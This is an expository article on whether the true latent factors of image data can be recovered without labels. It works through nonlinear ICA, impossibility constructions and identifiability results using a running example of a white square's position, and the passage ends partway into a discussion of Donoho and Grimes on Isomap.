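# The ground-truth problem in unsupervised disentanglement

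## What it means to recover the true factors

Unsupervised disentanglement is a machine learning problem in which a learner receives a large set of unlabelled observations, such as photographs, and has to find the few separate quantities that account for the differences between them. In photographs of faces, these might be head direction, hair length and lighting. In the usual model of how such data arise, described in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), a process draws a value for each hidden quantity, independently of the others, and then produces an observation from those values.

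The word "disentanglement" has no agreed definition, as Cunningham (2026) notes in *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA*, and Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) call it vague in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*. Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021) use a common definition in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?* A representation is disentangled if each learned coordinate depends on exactly one true factor, and entangled if a coordinate mixes several. The learned coordinates can be in any order and on any scale.

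In one simple dataset that Horan and colleagues use, each image shows a white square on a black background. The square's horizontal position z1 and vertical position z2 vary independently and uniformly. Given 3,000 such images and no labels, can a learner recover horizontal and vertical position?

### From positions to pixels

The two positions, z1 and z2, are the latent factors, the hidden quantities assumed to generate each observation. The generator g maps them to an image x = g(z), where z = (z1, z2). If the image is 64 pixels on a side, x is a list of 4,096 brightness values, or a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Most points in that space look like static. The images of the square form a two-dimensional surface within it, called the image manifold, which g(z) traces out as z1 and z2 vary.

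The manifold is curved. If two images show the white square in well-separated places, their pixel-by-pixel average shows two grey squares. No position of a single white square produces that image, so the straight line between the two original images leaves the manifold.

Distances on the surface depend on how the image responds to a small change in each factor. If the edges of the square are slightly blurred, brightness varies smoothly and these responses can be written as derivatives. The Jacobian J is the matrix of the generator's partial derivatives, here with 4,096 rows, one per pixel, and two columns, one per factor. Column 1 gives the rate at which each pixel changes as the square moves right. Pixels along the right edge brighten, pixels along the left edge darken, and the rest do not change. Column 2 gives the same rates for upward movement, where pixels along the top edge brighten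 and those along the bottom edge darken.

A small step dz in the factors changes the image by J dz, and the squared length of that change is

dzᵀ (JᵀJ) dz.

The 2 × 2 matrix JᵀJ is the induced metric, which Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) call the pullback metric in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*. They explain that the length of a path through the latent space is the length of the path the generator maps it to in the space of observations. The diagonal entries of JᵀJ are the squared lengths of the columns of J, so they measure how strongly the image responds to each factor. The off-diagonal entry is the dot product of the two columns, which is zero when the two factors change the image in perpendicular directions.

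For the square, the off-diagonal entry of JᵀJ is zero. The two columns of J overlap only near the corners, where their products cancel because they are positive at the top right and bottom left and negative at the other two. The diagonal entries are equal because the square is as tall as it is wide, and they stay the same wherever the square sits inside the frame. So JᵀJ is a constant times the identity matrix I, and a suitable unit of length makes the constant 1.

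A generator whose Jacobian J satisfies JᵀJ = I everywhere is a local isometry, so a small step in the factors changes the image by the same distance. Two conditions relax this requirement.

- A conformal map has JᵀJ equal to a positive number times I, where the number may vary from point to point. A Mercator chart of the Earth is an example. A centimetre on the chart stands for fewer kilometres near the pole than at the equator, but at any one place the scale is the same in every direction.
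- An orthogonal map has a diagonal JᵀJ. The factors still change the image in perpendicular directions, each with its own strength. Polar coordinates in the plane behave this way, with JᵀJ = diag(1, r²): the further out a point lies, the further it travels for the same change of angle.

A manifold is flat if, near every point, some choice of coordinates makes JᵀJ = I, and curved otherwise. A flat manifold can still be bent. A sheet of paper rolled into a tube stays flat because rolling doesn't stretch it, whereas a patch of a sphere is curved because no coordinates on it satisfy the condition. The manifold of square images is also bent but flat.

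### Why the images do not fix the coordinates

Let q be any invertible function of the factors. Then

x = g(z),

z′ = q(z) and g′ = g∘q⁻¹ give g′(z′) = g(q⁻¹(q(z))) = g(z) = x.

The new factors z′ and the new generator g′ make the same images as the old pair, each with the same probability, so it is impossible to tell from any number of images which pair produced them. In the square example, z1′ = z1 + z2 and z2′ = z1 − z2 give the square's position along the two diagonals of the frame. The new generator computes the ordinary positions from these and then draws the square. An invertible change of latent coordinates that leaves the set of generated images unchanged is called a reparameterisation.

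Some reparameterisations do no harm. The factors can be listed in any order, and each can be expressed on a different scale, such as pixels, centimetres or the logarithm of centimetres, as long as the change involves that factor alone. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, accept these ambiguities because there is no canonical coordinate system and the factors remain separate. Mixing the factors does cause a problem. If z1 and z2 are the horizontal and vertical positions of a square, then neither z1 + z2 nor z1 − z2 is either position, and moving the square sideways means changing both values at once.

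Whether a change of coordinates preserves the induced metric does not determine whether it is harmless or harmful. As Cunningham sets out, a change of coordinates q turns the metric JᵀJ into Kᵀ(JᵀJ)K, where K is the Jacobian of q⁻¹. For a local isometry, JᵀJ = I, so a rotation K = R gives RᵀIR = I. Turning the axes by 45 degrees therefore preserves the local isometry even though it mixes the factors completely. Replacing z1 by its logarithm keeps the factors as separate as before but destroys the isometry, as Horan and colleagues point out with this same family of images.

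Requiring the factors to be independent excludes some mixtures. The diagonal coordinates fail this test because when z1 + z2 is at its maximum, the square is in a corner and z1 − z2 must be zero. Simon and colleagues give the example of a ball on a field, whose position can be described by Cartesian coordinates (x, y) or by distance and angle from the centre. They point out that if the ball is equally likely to be anywhere, independence favours (x, y). This is true for a rectangular field, but on a circular field distance and angle are independent while x and y are not, so the same criterion favours the polar coordinates.

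Another way to reduce the ambiguity is to restrict the generator, for instance to linear functions or local isometries. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022) proved in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* that the remaining ambiguity consists of exactly the transformations that both the restrictions on generators and the restrictions on factor distributions allow. If the factor distribution is fixed in advance, only measure-preserving maps, which leave that distribution unchanged, can remain. Many of these maps are nonlinear and mix the factors, and the impossibility theorems rely on them.

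### Identifiable up to a group

A model is identifiable if different parameter values always produce different data distributions. Hyvärinen and colleagues give a simulated coin as an example of a model that is not identifiable. A program draws a number from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ and outputs heads if the number is positive. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so even infinitely many tosses could not determine μ and σ separately.

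Latent factors usually can't be fully identified, because their order and scale remain undetermined. The useful definition of identifiability therefore allows a specified ambiguity. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) starts with a class of generators, a class of factor distributions, and a group S of transformations, meaning a collection of invertible maps that contains the inverse of each map and the composition of any two. The model is identifiable up to S if, whenever g(z) and g′(z′) have the same distribution, the map g′⁻¹∘g from one set of factors to the other belongs to S. Any two models that fit the data exactly then differ only by a transformation in S.

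How useful such a guarantee is depends on the group. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) lists three standard classes: reordering and rescaling the factors, reordering them and applying an arbitrary smooth invertible function to each one separately, and affine maps (invertible linear maps followed by a shift). Rigid motions (rotations or reflections followed by a shift) also belong on the list because they preserve JᵀJ = I.

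| Identifiable up to | What a learner might return for the square | Are the positions separate? |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering and rescaling | (2·z2, −z1) | Yes |
| Reordering and a function of each factor alone | (z2³, 5·z1) | Yes |
| Rigid motions | (0.87·z1 − 0.5·z2, 0.5·z1 + 0.87·z2) | In general no |
| Affine maps | (z1 + z2, z1 + 2·z2 + 3) | In general no |

### The linear case

For linear generators, the problem has a classical solution, linear independent component analysis (ICA). *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) gives the standard illustration of a room with two speakers and two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, so x = As, where s holds the voices and the matrix A holds the unknown weights. The task is to recover the voices from the recordings alone. If the sources are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian, A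 and s are identifiable up to reordering and rescaling. Hyvärinen and colleagues credit the result to Comon in 1994 and trace proofs to Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s.

Two independent uniform sources, plotted against each other, fill a square evenly. A linear mixture turns the square into a parallelogram whose edges point along the columns of the mixing matrix A, so one could read A off the plot. Two independent Gaussian sources of equal variance instead form a round cloud, whose density depends only on s1² + s2². Rotating the cloud leaves it unchanged, so no method can detect or undo the rotation from the data.

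In general, a learner first whitens the data, transforming it so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have unit variance. This leaves only a rotation or reflection to find. The central limit theorem suggests a method. A sum of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than its parts, so the learner rotates the axes until the coordinates are as far from Gaussian as possible. One measure of this distance is kurtosis, which for a variable y with mean zero and unit variance is E[y⁴] − 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian and −1.2 for a uniform variable. A mixture of two uniform sources at an angle θ has kurtosis −1.2(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ), which is −0.75 at 30 degrees and −0.6 at 45. It reaches −1.2 only when the mixture is one of the sources. With Gaussian sources, the kurtosis is 0 at every angle, so the learner cannot use it to choose a rotation.

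Hyvärinen and colleagues also give a short proof for smooth densities. Suppose that both s and x = As have independent coordinates, with A a rotation or reflection. Because the coordinates of x are independent, the log density of x is a sum of one-variable functions, so its mixed second derivatives are all zero. This means that A D Aᵀ = C, where C is diagonal and D is the diagonal matrix of second derivatives of the sources' log densities. If the entries of D are all distinct at some point, the uniqueness of eigenvectors implies that A can only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs. If the sources are Gaussian with equal variance, D is a constant multiple of I, so every rotation satisfies the equation.

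Linear ICA does not apply directly to the pixels of the square images, because their generator is not linear. It becomes useful only after another method has recovered the positions up to a linear mixture.

### Scoring a recovery

When the true factors are known, as they are for synthetic images, the usual score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). *ICE-BeeM* (Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues, 2020) describes how to compute it by matching true factors one-to-one with learned coordinates so that the total absolute correlation is as high as possible, then averaging the matched correlations. A perfect recovery scores 1, and reordering or linearly rescaling the learned coordinates doesn't change the score.

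A mean correlation coefficient of 0.7 for two factors may indicate complete mixing. Suppose two independent factors of equal variance are rotated by an angle θ. The first learned coordinate, cos θ·z1 − sin θ·z2, has correlation cos θ with z1 and, ignoring sign, sin θ with z2. A rotation of 30 degrees therefore scores 0.87. The score falls to 0.71 at 45 degrees, where each coordinate contains both factors equally, and rises again beyond that because the matching swaps the coordinates. So 0.71 is the lowest score a rotation of two factors can get. Skewed linear mixtures, in which the two learned coordinates nearly coincide, can fall towards 0.5. More factors also lower the minimum. For example, a rotation that spreads four factors evenly over four coordinates scores 0.5.

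MCC can also fall after a harmless change. With the position centred on zero, a learner that returns z1³ and z2³ has separated the factors perfectly but scores 0.92. With ninth powers it would score 0.69, lower than the worst rotation. Joshi and colleagues recommend rank correlation where such rescalings are acceptable. They also found that a linear mixture can score close to 1 when the factors are correlated, and that random numbers scored 0.83 when there were only two samples per learned coordinate. The square images avoid both problems because their factors are independent and samples are easy to generate.

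### Three positions

Locatello and colleagues argue that unlabelled data alone cannot determine which factors are the true ones, so a learner needs either supervision or an inductive bias, an assumption in the method or its training that makes it prefer some of the solutions that fit the data. Horan and colleagues, and more recently Simon and colleagues, argue that the geometry of the data can determine the true factors if the true generator meets a condition such as local isometry or orthogonality. Syrota and colleagues argue that without restrictive assumptions a learner can find only a class of equivalent descriptions, and they look for what those descriptions share, such as distances along the image manifold.

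## The case that unlabelled data cannot settle the matter

Linear ICA succeeds because it allows only matrices as generators. Nonlinear ICA still assumes independent factors but allows any smooth, invertible generator, which is closer to how images arise. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) showed in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* that this problem always has infinitely many solutions unless the generators are restricted, and they gave methods for constructing whole families of solutions. One method turns any data into independent coordinates. Another scrambles a correct solution without changing the distribution of the data.

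### The Darmois construction

Darmois published the older recipe in 1952. Suppose a learner has located every image on the image manifold by two numbers, x1 and x2, which may be any coordinates at all. The construction replaces them with

y1 = P(X1 ≤ x1),

y2 = P(X2 ≤ x2 | X1 = x1).

Here y1 is the share of all images whose first number is at most x1. To get y2, the learner takes only the images whose first number equals x1 and computes the share of those whose second number is at most x2. Such a share is always uniform between 0 and 1, because a tenth of the images have a share of at most 0.1, and so on. Since y2 is uniform for every value of x1, it is independent of x1 and therefore of y1. With more coordinates, the learner conditions each one on all those before it. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) gives this general form, which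 always produces n independent uniform variables.

The trouble comes from the free choice of the first coordinate. Take the white square, with both positions uniform between 0 and 1, and let the first coordinate be s = z1 + z2, the position along one diagonal. The pair (z1 + z2, z1 − z2) failed the independence test because the range of z1 − z2 shrinks as the square nears a corner. The Darmois construction repairs this by measuring how far the square has gone along whatever range is available:

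- for s ≤ 1, y1 = s²/2 and y2 = z1/s;
- for s > 1, y1 = 1 − (2 − s)²/2 and y2 = (z1 − s + 1)/(2 − s).

A square at (0.2, 0.6) gets the new coordinates (0.32, 0.25). Moving it sideways to (0.4, 0.6) changes them to (0.5, 0.4). One true factor has moved and both new coordinates have changed, yet y1 and y2 are as independent and as uniform as the true positions. (This particular solution has a crease along the line s = 1, but the constructions below are smooth.)

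The diagonal was an arbitrary choice. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that any function of the data could serve as the first coordinate, and so could pass for an independent factor. Non-Gaussianity makes the linear case solvable, but it doesn't help here. In linear ICA a learner can only rescale a recovered factor, so the shape of its distribution carries information. In the nonlinear case, the learner can complete the construction and then apply a separate nonlinear function to each coordinate, giving it any distribution, including the exact distribution of the true factor.

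Gresele and colleagues add that the construction produces independent coordinates even when the true factors were not independent. Finding independent coordinates is therefore no evidence that independent factors produced the data.

Gresele and colleagues tested whether a principle from research on causal discovery could exclude these contrived-looking solutions. The principle requires that the generator not be tuned to the distribution of its inputs. Formally, the logarithm of the generator's local change of volume must be uncorrelated with the density of the factors. The Darmois solution always meets this condition because its factors are uniform, so their density is constant and cannot correlate with anything. Gresele and colleagues concluded that a useful principle would have to constrain the generator itself, and proposed requiring the columns of its Jacobian to be perpendicular.

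### Rotations that depend on the radius

The other construction starts from a correct solution and disturbs it. Buchholz and colleagues, who credit it to Hyvärinen and Pajunen, describe it for factors that are uniformly distributed on a square or cube. In the square, it rotates each point about a chosen interior point a, through an angle θ(r) that depends only on the point's distance r from a. The angle falls smoothly to zero before the circle of radius r reaches the edge.

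In polar coordinates around a, the map sends (r, φ) to (r, φ + θ(r)). It rotates each thin ring around a by an angle that depends on the ring's radius, which doesn't change the area of any patch on the ring. Probability is proportional to area under a uniform distribution, so the map is measure-preserving, and the new coordinates are still independent and uniform on the same square.

Let the centre be (0.5, 0.5), and let the rotation angle be 90 degrees up to a distance of 0.2, falling to zero at 0.5. An image with the white square at (0.6, 0.5) then has the latent coordinates (0.5, 0.6). Within 0.2 of the centre, the new coordinates are (1 − z2, z1), so the first gives the vertical position, reversed, and the second gives the horizontal position. In the corners of the frame the coordinates are unchanged, so the first still gives the horizontal position. Between the two regions, each coordinate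 mixes both positions. Someone who checked this model only on images with the square in a corner would find no errors, but would then misread images with the square near the centre.

Buchholz and colleagues use such maps to show that, for any smooth invertible generator, uncountably many smooth deformations produce the same distribution of data and agree with the original generator everywhere near the boundary of the latent square. So even if a learner had the true positions for every image in which the white square is near the edge of its range, it could not work out the positions in the interior. One can also apply several of these rotations in turn, with different centres and angle functions, and Buchholz and colleagues expect the set of remaining solutions to be infinite-dimensional.

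### Complete mixing

A radius-dependent rotation leaves some regions unmixed. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the mixing can be total. Their Theorem 1 concerns any two or more independent factors whose joint distribution has a density p(z) = p(z1)·p(z2)·…·p(zd). It states that there is an infinite family of invertible maps q from the range of the factors to itself with two properties:

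- q(z) has exactly the same distribution as z;
- ∂q_i/∂z_j ≠ 0 for every i and j, at almost every point.

By the second property, moving any one true factor moves every new coordinate.

The proof constructs q explicitly. Let F_i be the distribution function of factor i, so F_i(z_i) is the probability that the factor is at most z_i, and let Φ be the distribution function of a standard Gaussian.

1. Apply F_i to each factor separately. The results are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
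2. Apply Φ⁻¹ to each. The results are independent standard Gaussians.
3. Multiply the vector of Gaussians by an orthogonal matrix A (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries. The results are again independent standard Gaussians, because the cloud is round.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, applying Φ and F_i⁻¹ to each coordinate.

Only step 3 mixes the coordinates, because steps 1, 2 and 4 act on each one separately. By the chain rule, ∂q_i/∂z_j is A_ij, which is chosen to be nonzero, multiplied by nonzero derivatives of one-variable functions. To show that suitable matrices exist in any dimension, Locatello and colleagues pick a number α between 0 and 0.5, form the unit vector v with first entry √α and all other entries √((1 − α)/(d − 1)), and set A = I − 2vvᵀ. Each value of α gives a different matrix, and so a different solution.

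The white square's factors are already uniform, so step 1 does nothing. A rotation of 45 degrees changes four positions as follows.

| True position | As Gaussians | After rotation | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0.9, 0.5) | (1.28, 0) | (0.91, 0.91) | (0.82, 0.82) |
| (0.5, 0.9) | (0, 1.28) | (−0.91, 0.91) | (0.18, 0.82) |
| (0.9, 0.9) | (1.28, 1.28) | (0, 1.81) | (0.5, 0.97) |

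At the centre, (0.5, 0.5), both new coordinates are also 0.5. Moving the white square right from the centre to (0.9, 0.5) raises both to 0.82. Moving it up from the centre raises one and lowers the other. With the new generator g′ = g∘q⁻¹, raising the first input from 0.5 to 0.9 while holding the second at 0.5 moves the square right and down, to (0.82, 0.18).

Rotating the two uniform positions directly would not work, because it would turn the evenly filled square into a diamond and linear ICA would detect the tilt. Mapping the positions to Gaussians first avoids this. Their joint distribution is then round, so rotation leaves it unchanged, and mapping back restores the upright square. Locatello and colleagues regard this as the main novelty of their result, since it gives complete mixing even for distributions that have no rotational symmetry.

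The factors need not be independent. Locatello and colleagues proved the theorem for independent factors and expected it to extend to dependent ones. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, proved that a model with any fixed distribution over its factors has the same defect. The Darmois construction shows why. Applying it to the dependent factors gives independent uniform variables. Carrying out steps 2 and 3 on these variables and then transforming back gives factors with the original distribution, including its dependencies, but different values. So knowing in advance exactly how head direction and lighting are correlated in a set of photographs would not help a learner.

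### Why more images do not help

In most of machine learning, more data gradually removes uncertainty. For example, a classifier that copies the labels of the nearest training examples approaches the right answer as the examples fill the space. Locatello and colleagues contrast this with unlabelled data, where even infinitely many images would determine only the distribution of images, which a model shares with all its reparameterisations.

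Two different worlds could produce the same images. In one, the factors are the white square's horizontal and vertical positions. In the other, the factors are the new coordinates in the table, and a device with two dials converts them into a position before drawing the square. A procedure that works from images alone would return the same representation in both worlds, or the same spread of representations if it involves chance. A representation that separates the factors of one world mixes the factors of the other, so no procedure of this kind can succeed in both.

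This applies to the variational autoencoder (VAE), the standard tool for unsupervised disentanglement. A VAE has an encoder network that maps images to latent coordinates and a decoder network that maps them back, and it is trained so that the distribution of its generated images matches the data. Khemakhem and colleagues stress that a good match shows only that the model has the right distribution of images, and that the learned distribution over latent coordinates is in general meaningless. Hyvärinen and colleagues find it curious that so many such models assume Gaussian factors, because this adds the rotation problem of linear ICA to the nonlinear one.

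### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns arbitrary generators. Locatello and colleagues say it does not make unsupervised disentanglement hopeless in practice, since real generators may have structure that a learner could exploit. But they insist that the method then needs an inductive bias, and that the dataset must be one for which the solutions the method favours are the true ones. They ask researchers to state both openly. They trained more than 12,000 models and found no reliable way to pick out the good ones without labels.

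The white square shows what such structure might be. With the true positions as inputs, equal steps move the square by equal distances. In the mixed generator, raising the first input from 0.5 to 0.9 moves the square by 0.45 of its range, but the much smaller step from 0.9 to 0.99 moves it by a further 0.19. A learner that accepted only local isometries would reject this generator, and the theorem doesn't apply to such a learner.

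Defenders of the impossibility result can accept this and still disagree. From enough images, a learner can establish that the image manifold is flat, and so that some coordinates on it make the generator a local isometry, but not that the images were generated from those coordinates. The device with two dials would give the same flat manifold. That the true generator is an isometry is therefore an assumption about the world that unlabelled images can't confirm. The dispute with the geometric side is mainly about how plausible this assumption is for a given dataset.

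### Extra information from a label or from time

Hyvärinen and colleagues attribute the failure to the assumption that each observation is an independent draw from the same distribution, and they propose dropping it. In their setup, the learner receives a further observation u with each image, such as a class label, a time stamp or the identity of the camera. The factors are assumed to be independent given u, but their distributions change with u. A rival solution must then reproduce the data for every value of u with a single generator.

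A second group of images can rule out a rotation that the first group allows. In this example, the positions of the white square are Gaussian. In group A the horizontal and vertical positions have equal variance, so the cloud of positions is round and a rotation leaves it unchanged. In group B the horizontal variance is four times the vertical variance, so the cloud is an ellipse lying along the horizontal axis. A 45-degree rotation tilts the ellipse, which makes the two new coordinates correlated within group B. The model does not allow this correlation, so the rotation is no longer a solution.

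Khemakhem and colleagues turned the idea into a general theorem for n factors and generators that need only be injective, meaning that different factor values always give different images. Given u, each factor follows a distribution of exponential-family form, a broad class that includes the Gaussian:

p(z_i | u) ∝ Q_i(z_i) · exp( Σ_j T_ij(z_i) λ_ij(u) ),

where j runs from 1 to k. The functions T_ij summarise the factor and the numbers λ_ij(u) say how its distribution shifts with u. For a Gaussian whose mean and variance both change, k = 2 and the summaries are z and z².

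The core of the argument is a subtraction. In the noiseless case, the log density of an image x given u is the sum of the log densities of its factors, minus a term for how much the generator stretches volume at that point. Neither this term nor Q_i depends on u. Subtracting the log density of the same image under a reference value u0 therefore removes both, and with them everything that depends on the unknown shape of the generator. Up to a constant, what remains is

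Σ_i Σ_j T_ij(z_i) · (λ_ij(u) − λ_ij(u0)).

A rival model that fits the data must give the same differences at every image. Using nk further values of u gives nk linear equations. If the matrix of differences in λ is invertible, the learner's summaries must be a linear function of the true ones. Under further conditions, which hold for instance when k is at least 2 and the generator is smooth enough, the linear function can only reorder the factors, so each factor is recovered up to a function of that factor alone.

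The guarantee requires nk + 1 distinct values of u, which means five groups of images for two Gaussian positions whose means and variances change. The groups must also differ enough to make the matrix invertible. If the vertical position had the same distribution in all five, the matrix would not be invertible and the guarantee would fail. Khemakhem and colleagues also prove that the factors cannot be separated this way when they are Gaussian and only their means change. Every group is then a round cloud of the same size around its own centre, and a learner can rotate all the clouds and their centres together.

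In simulations they mixed up to five factors with a neural network and divided the data into 40 groups of 1,000 samples. Their method reached an MCC above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE and two variants designed for disentanglement failed to recover the factors. The simulated factors satisfied the theorem's assumptions by construction, so the result confirms the theory more than it predicts performance on photographs. They have also withdrawn the published paper's extension of the theorem to discrete observations, after finding an error in the proof.

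Restricting the generator can reduce the number of groups needed. *Nonlinear ICA Using Volume-Preserving Transformations* shows that, under mild further conditions, two distinct groups of data are enough if the generator preserves volume, because the main remaining ambiguity is then a rotation. Two groups are not enough without this restriction, and Buchholz and colleagues proved that volume preservation alone does not identify the factors, even when their distribution is known. This is because the radius-dependent rotations also preserve volume.

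Time can serve as u. In a video of the white square, the new coordinates would have to be independent of each other across different moments as well as within a single frame, and the Darmois construction guarantees only independence within a frame. In some cases, time still adds nothing. For example, if both positions are Gaussian and vary over time with identical statistics, rotating the whole path gives another path with the same statistics, so the data cannot reveal the rotation.

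### Pairs of images

A learner can also use pairs of images that have some factors in common, such as two photographs of different people wearing the same glasses. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, compare three kinds of help: labels for some of the factors, pairs known to share certain factors, and pairs ranked by which image has more of a given factor. They note that it is often easier to find pairs that share a factor than to label the factor. A style of glasses, for example, is hard to describe with a number.

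They split disentanglement into two properties to say what each kind of help guarantees. A learned coordinate is consistent with size if the drawn object's size never changes while that coordinate is fixed. The coordinate is restricted to size if changing it alone changes nothing except size. Disentanglement requires both properties, and neither implies the other.

Suppose the square also varies in brightness, and every image comes with a brightness label. A learner can make its first coordinate equal to brightness and get the other two by applying a radius-dependent rotation to the square's position, with an angle that grows with brightness. All three coordinates are still independent and uniform, and the model fits both images and labels. The first coordinate is consistent with brightness but not restricted to it, because changing it while holding the other two fixed also moves the square.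 This weakness is general to methods that label one group of factors and leave the rest to the learner, as methods that separate an image's content from its style often do.

Shu and colleagues derive rules for combining partial guarantees. If two coordinates together are consistent with brightness and horizontal position, and an overlapping pair of coordinates is consistent with horizontal and vertical position, then the shared coordinate is consistent with horizontal position alone. If every coordinate is consistent with its own factor, the whole representation is disentangled. So a collection of paired observations can guarantee disentanglement, which labels for a single factor can't, provided that the collection covers every factor and someone knows which factors each pair shares.

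Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, dropped that last requirement. In their model, the second image of a pair shares some factors with the first, and the remaining k factors take new random values. The learner is given k but not which factors changed. They proved that any model that fits the distribution of pairs and satisfies the same assumptions recovers every factor, up to reordering the factors and transforming each one separately.

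The entangled coordinates for the white square fail under this rule. With k = 1, the two members of each pair differ in exactly one coordinate, as (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.5) do. In the entangled coordinates, that pair becomes (0.5, 0.5) and (0.82, 0.82), which differ in both. No model built on those coordinates can generate such pairs by changing only one coordinate.

The theorem assumes that all factors have the same continuous distribution, that the generator is smooth with a smooth inverse, and that k is fixed. It also assumes that the sets of shared factors vary enough that, for each factor, two randomly chosen sets can overlap in that factor alone. If there are four factors and the pairs always share either the first two or the last two, two sets never overlap in a single factor, so the theorem does not guarantee that a learner can tell the first factor from the second. If all factors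 change in every pair, the pairs are unrelated images and the original impossibility result applies again.

Locatello and colleagues admit that real data may not meet these conditions and offer a practical method that estimates k for each pair. The encoder gives a distribution for each latent coordinate of each image, and the method measures how much each coordinate's distribution differs between the two images. It treats a coordinate as shared if its difference falls below the midpoint between the largest and smallest differences across coordinates. It then averages the two distributions for every shared coordinate, so both images have the same distribution there. They trained more than 15,000 models on five datasets and found that the method reliably produced disentangled representations and that they could choose among the models without labels for the factors.

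The factors this recovers depend on how the pairs were produced. If each pair of white-square images were made by changing one of the entangled coordinates and keeping the other, the same theorem would identify the entangled coordinates as the true factors. "True" here means whatever the process behind the pairs changes separately. That meaning seems right for consecutive frames of a robot arm, where some joints move and others stay still, but it's much less clear which changes count as one factor in two photographs of the same street taken a year apart.

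### Interventions

Locatello and colleagues describe the second image in each pair as the result of an intervention, an outside action that sets some factors and leaves the others alone. An experimenter who can intervene may not need matched pairs. Suppose a lever fixes the horizontal position of the white square without affecting the vertical one, and the experimenter collects a separate set of images with the lever at 0.9. In the true coordinates, the first factor is constant across these images and the second varies as much as before. In the entangled coordinates of the table, both vary. The two Gaussian values from step 3 always add up to 1.81, so when one rises, the other falls. A learning method that assumes the lever fixes only one factor can therefore reject those coordinates.

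One setting of the lever, such as z1 = 0.9, is not enough. A radius-dependent rotation confined to a disc on the left side of the latent square never touches that line. It changes neither the distribution of the original images nor that of the experimental images, but it mixes the positions inside the disc. If the experimenter sets the lever to every value, and the learner knows which images share a setting, one new coordinate must be constant along each line of constant z1, so it depends on z1 alone. For smooth solutions with uniform factors, the other coordinate can only be z2 or 1 − z2, because no other smooth invertible map keeps it uniform at every setting. With a third factor, this last step fails for the same reason that brightness labels were not enough, so the experimenter needs a second lever.

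Interventions are harder to obtain than the other kinds of information. Someone must be able to act on the process that makes the images, and must know that each action changes only one factor. That is realistic for a robot or a rendering program, but impossible for a collection of existing photographs.

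## Donoho and Grimes: which image families have the geometry of their parameters

A collection of existing photographs comes without interventions, matched pairs or labels, so a learner has only the geometry of the images to go on. If equal steps in the true factors always produced equal steps along the image manifold, a learner could recover the factors by measuring distances along the manifold. Donoho and Grimes (2005), in *Image manifolds which are isometric to Euclidean space*, worked out which image families have this property.

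Donoho and Grimes examined Isomap, a method from 2000 that looks for a few coordinates underlying high-dimensional data. Its inventors had applied it to pictures of a face seen from many directions, and its coordinates tracked the viewpoint. Donoho and Grimes asked whether Isomap recovers the true parameters of such pictures. A failure on synthetic images might have come from too few images or coarse pixels, so they treated each image as a function on the continuous plane, considered the whole family of images instead of a sample, and asked what an ideal version of Isomap would return.

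### How Isomap works

Take images of a black disc of radius 1 on a white background, with the centre in a different place each time. The pixel distance between two such images is the square root of the area where they differ. Once the two discs no longer overlap, this distance is √(2π), or about 2.5, however far apart they are. Pixel distance is therefore only informative for close neighbours, and Isomap uses it only there:

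1. It links each image to its few nearest images and gives each link a length equal to the pixel distance.
2. For every pair of images, it finds the shortest route through the links. The length of the route is its estimate of the distance along the manifold.
3. It looks for points in a space of few dimensions whose straight-line distances match the route lengths.

The third step is multidimensional scaling. The classical version squares the distances in the table, subtracts from each entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column, adds back the mean of the whole table, and multiplies by −1/2. If the distances are straight-line distances between points, this produces the dot products of those points, measured from their centre. The leading eigenvectors of the new table, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, are the coordinates. Trosset and Büyükbaş (2020), in *Rehabilitating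 Isomap*, point out that the resulting axes are the principal axes of the cloud of points, so the first coordinate runs in the direction of greatest spread.

Donoho and Grimes call a family of images isometric to its parameters if the distance along the manifold is proportional to the distance between parameters,

G(z, z′) = c · ‖z − z′‖,

for every pair z and z′ and a single constant c. This asks for more than a local isometry, because it has to hold for distant pairs as well as neighbouring ones. If it holds, the third step returns the parameters up to a rigid motion and an overall scale.

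### Why sharp edges make every path infinitely long

The derivatives in JᵀJ exist only if the edges in the images are slightly blurred. With sharp edges, sliding the disc by a small distance r changes two thin crescents with a total area of about 4r, so the pixel distance is about 2√r, which isn't proportional to r. If the disc moves one radius in 100 steps, each step has length 0.2 and the path has length 20. With 10,000 steps, each has length 0.02 and the same path has length 200. The path length grows without limit as the steps get finer, so every path on the manifold is infinitely long and G is infinite for every pair of different images.

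Wakin, Donoho and colleagues explain in *The Multiscale Structure of Non-Differentiable Image Manifolds* (2005) why no change of coordinates can repair this. They blurred the disc by different amounts and compared the planes tangent to the resulting manifolds. The planes at blurs of 1/8 and 1/16 were 26.4 degrees apart. As the blur shrinks, the tangent plane keeps turning into new dimensions without converging. On a pixel grid, the turning stops only at the finest scale the grid can show.

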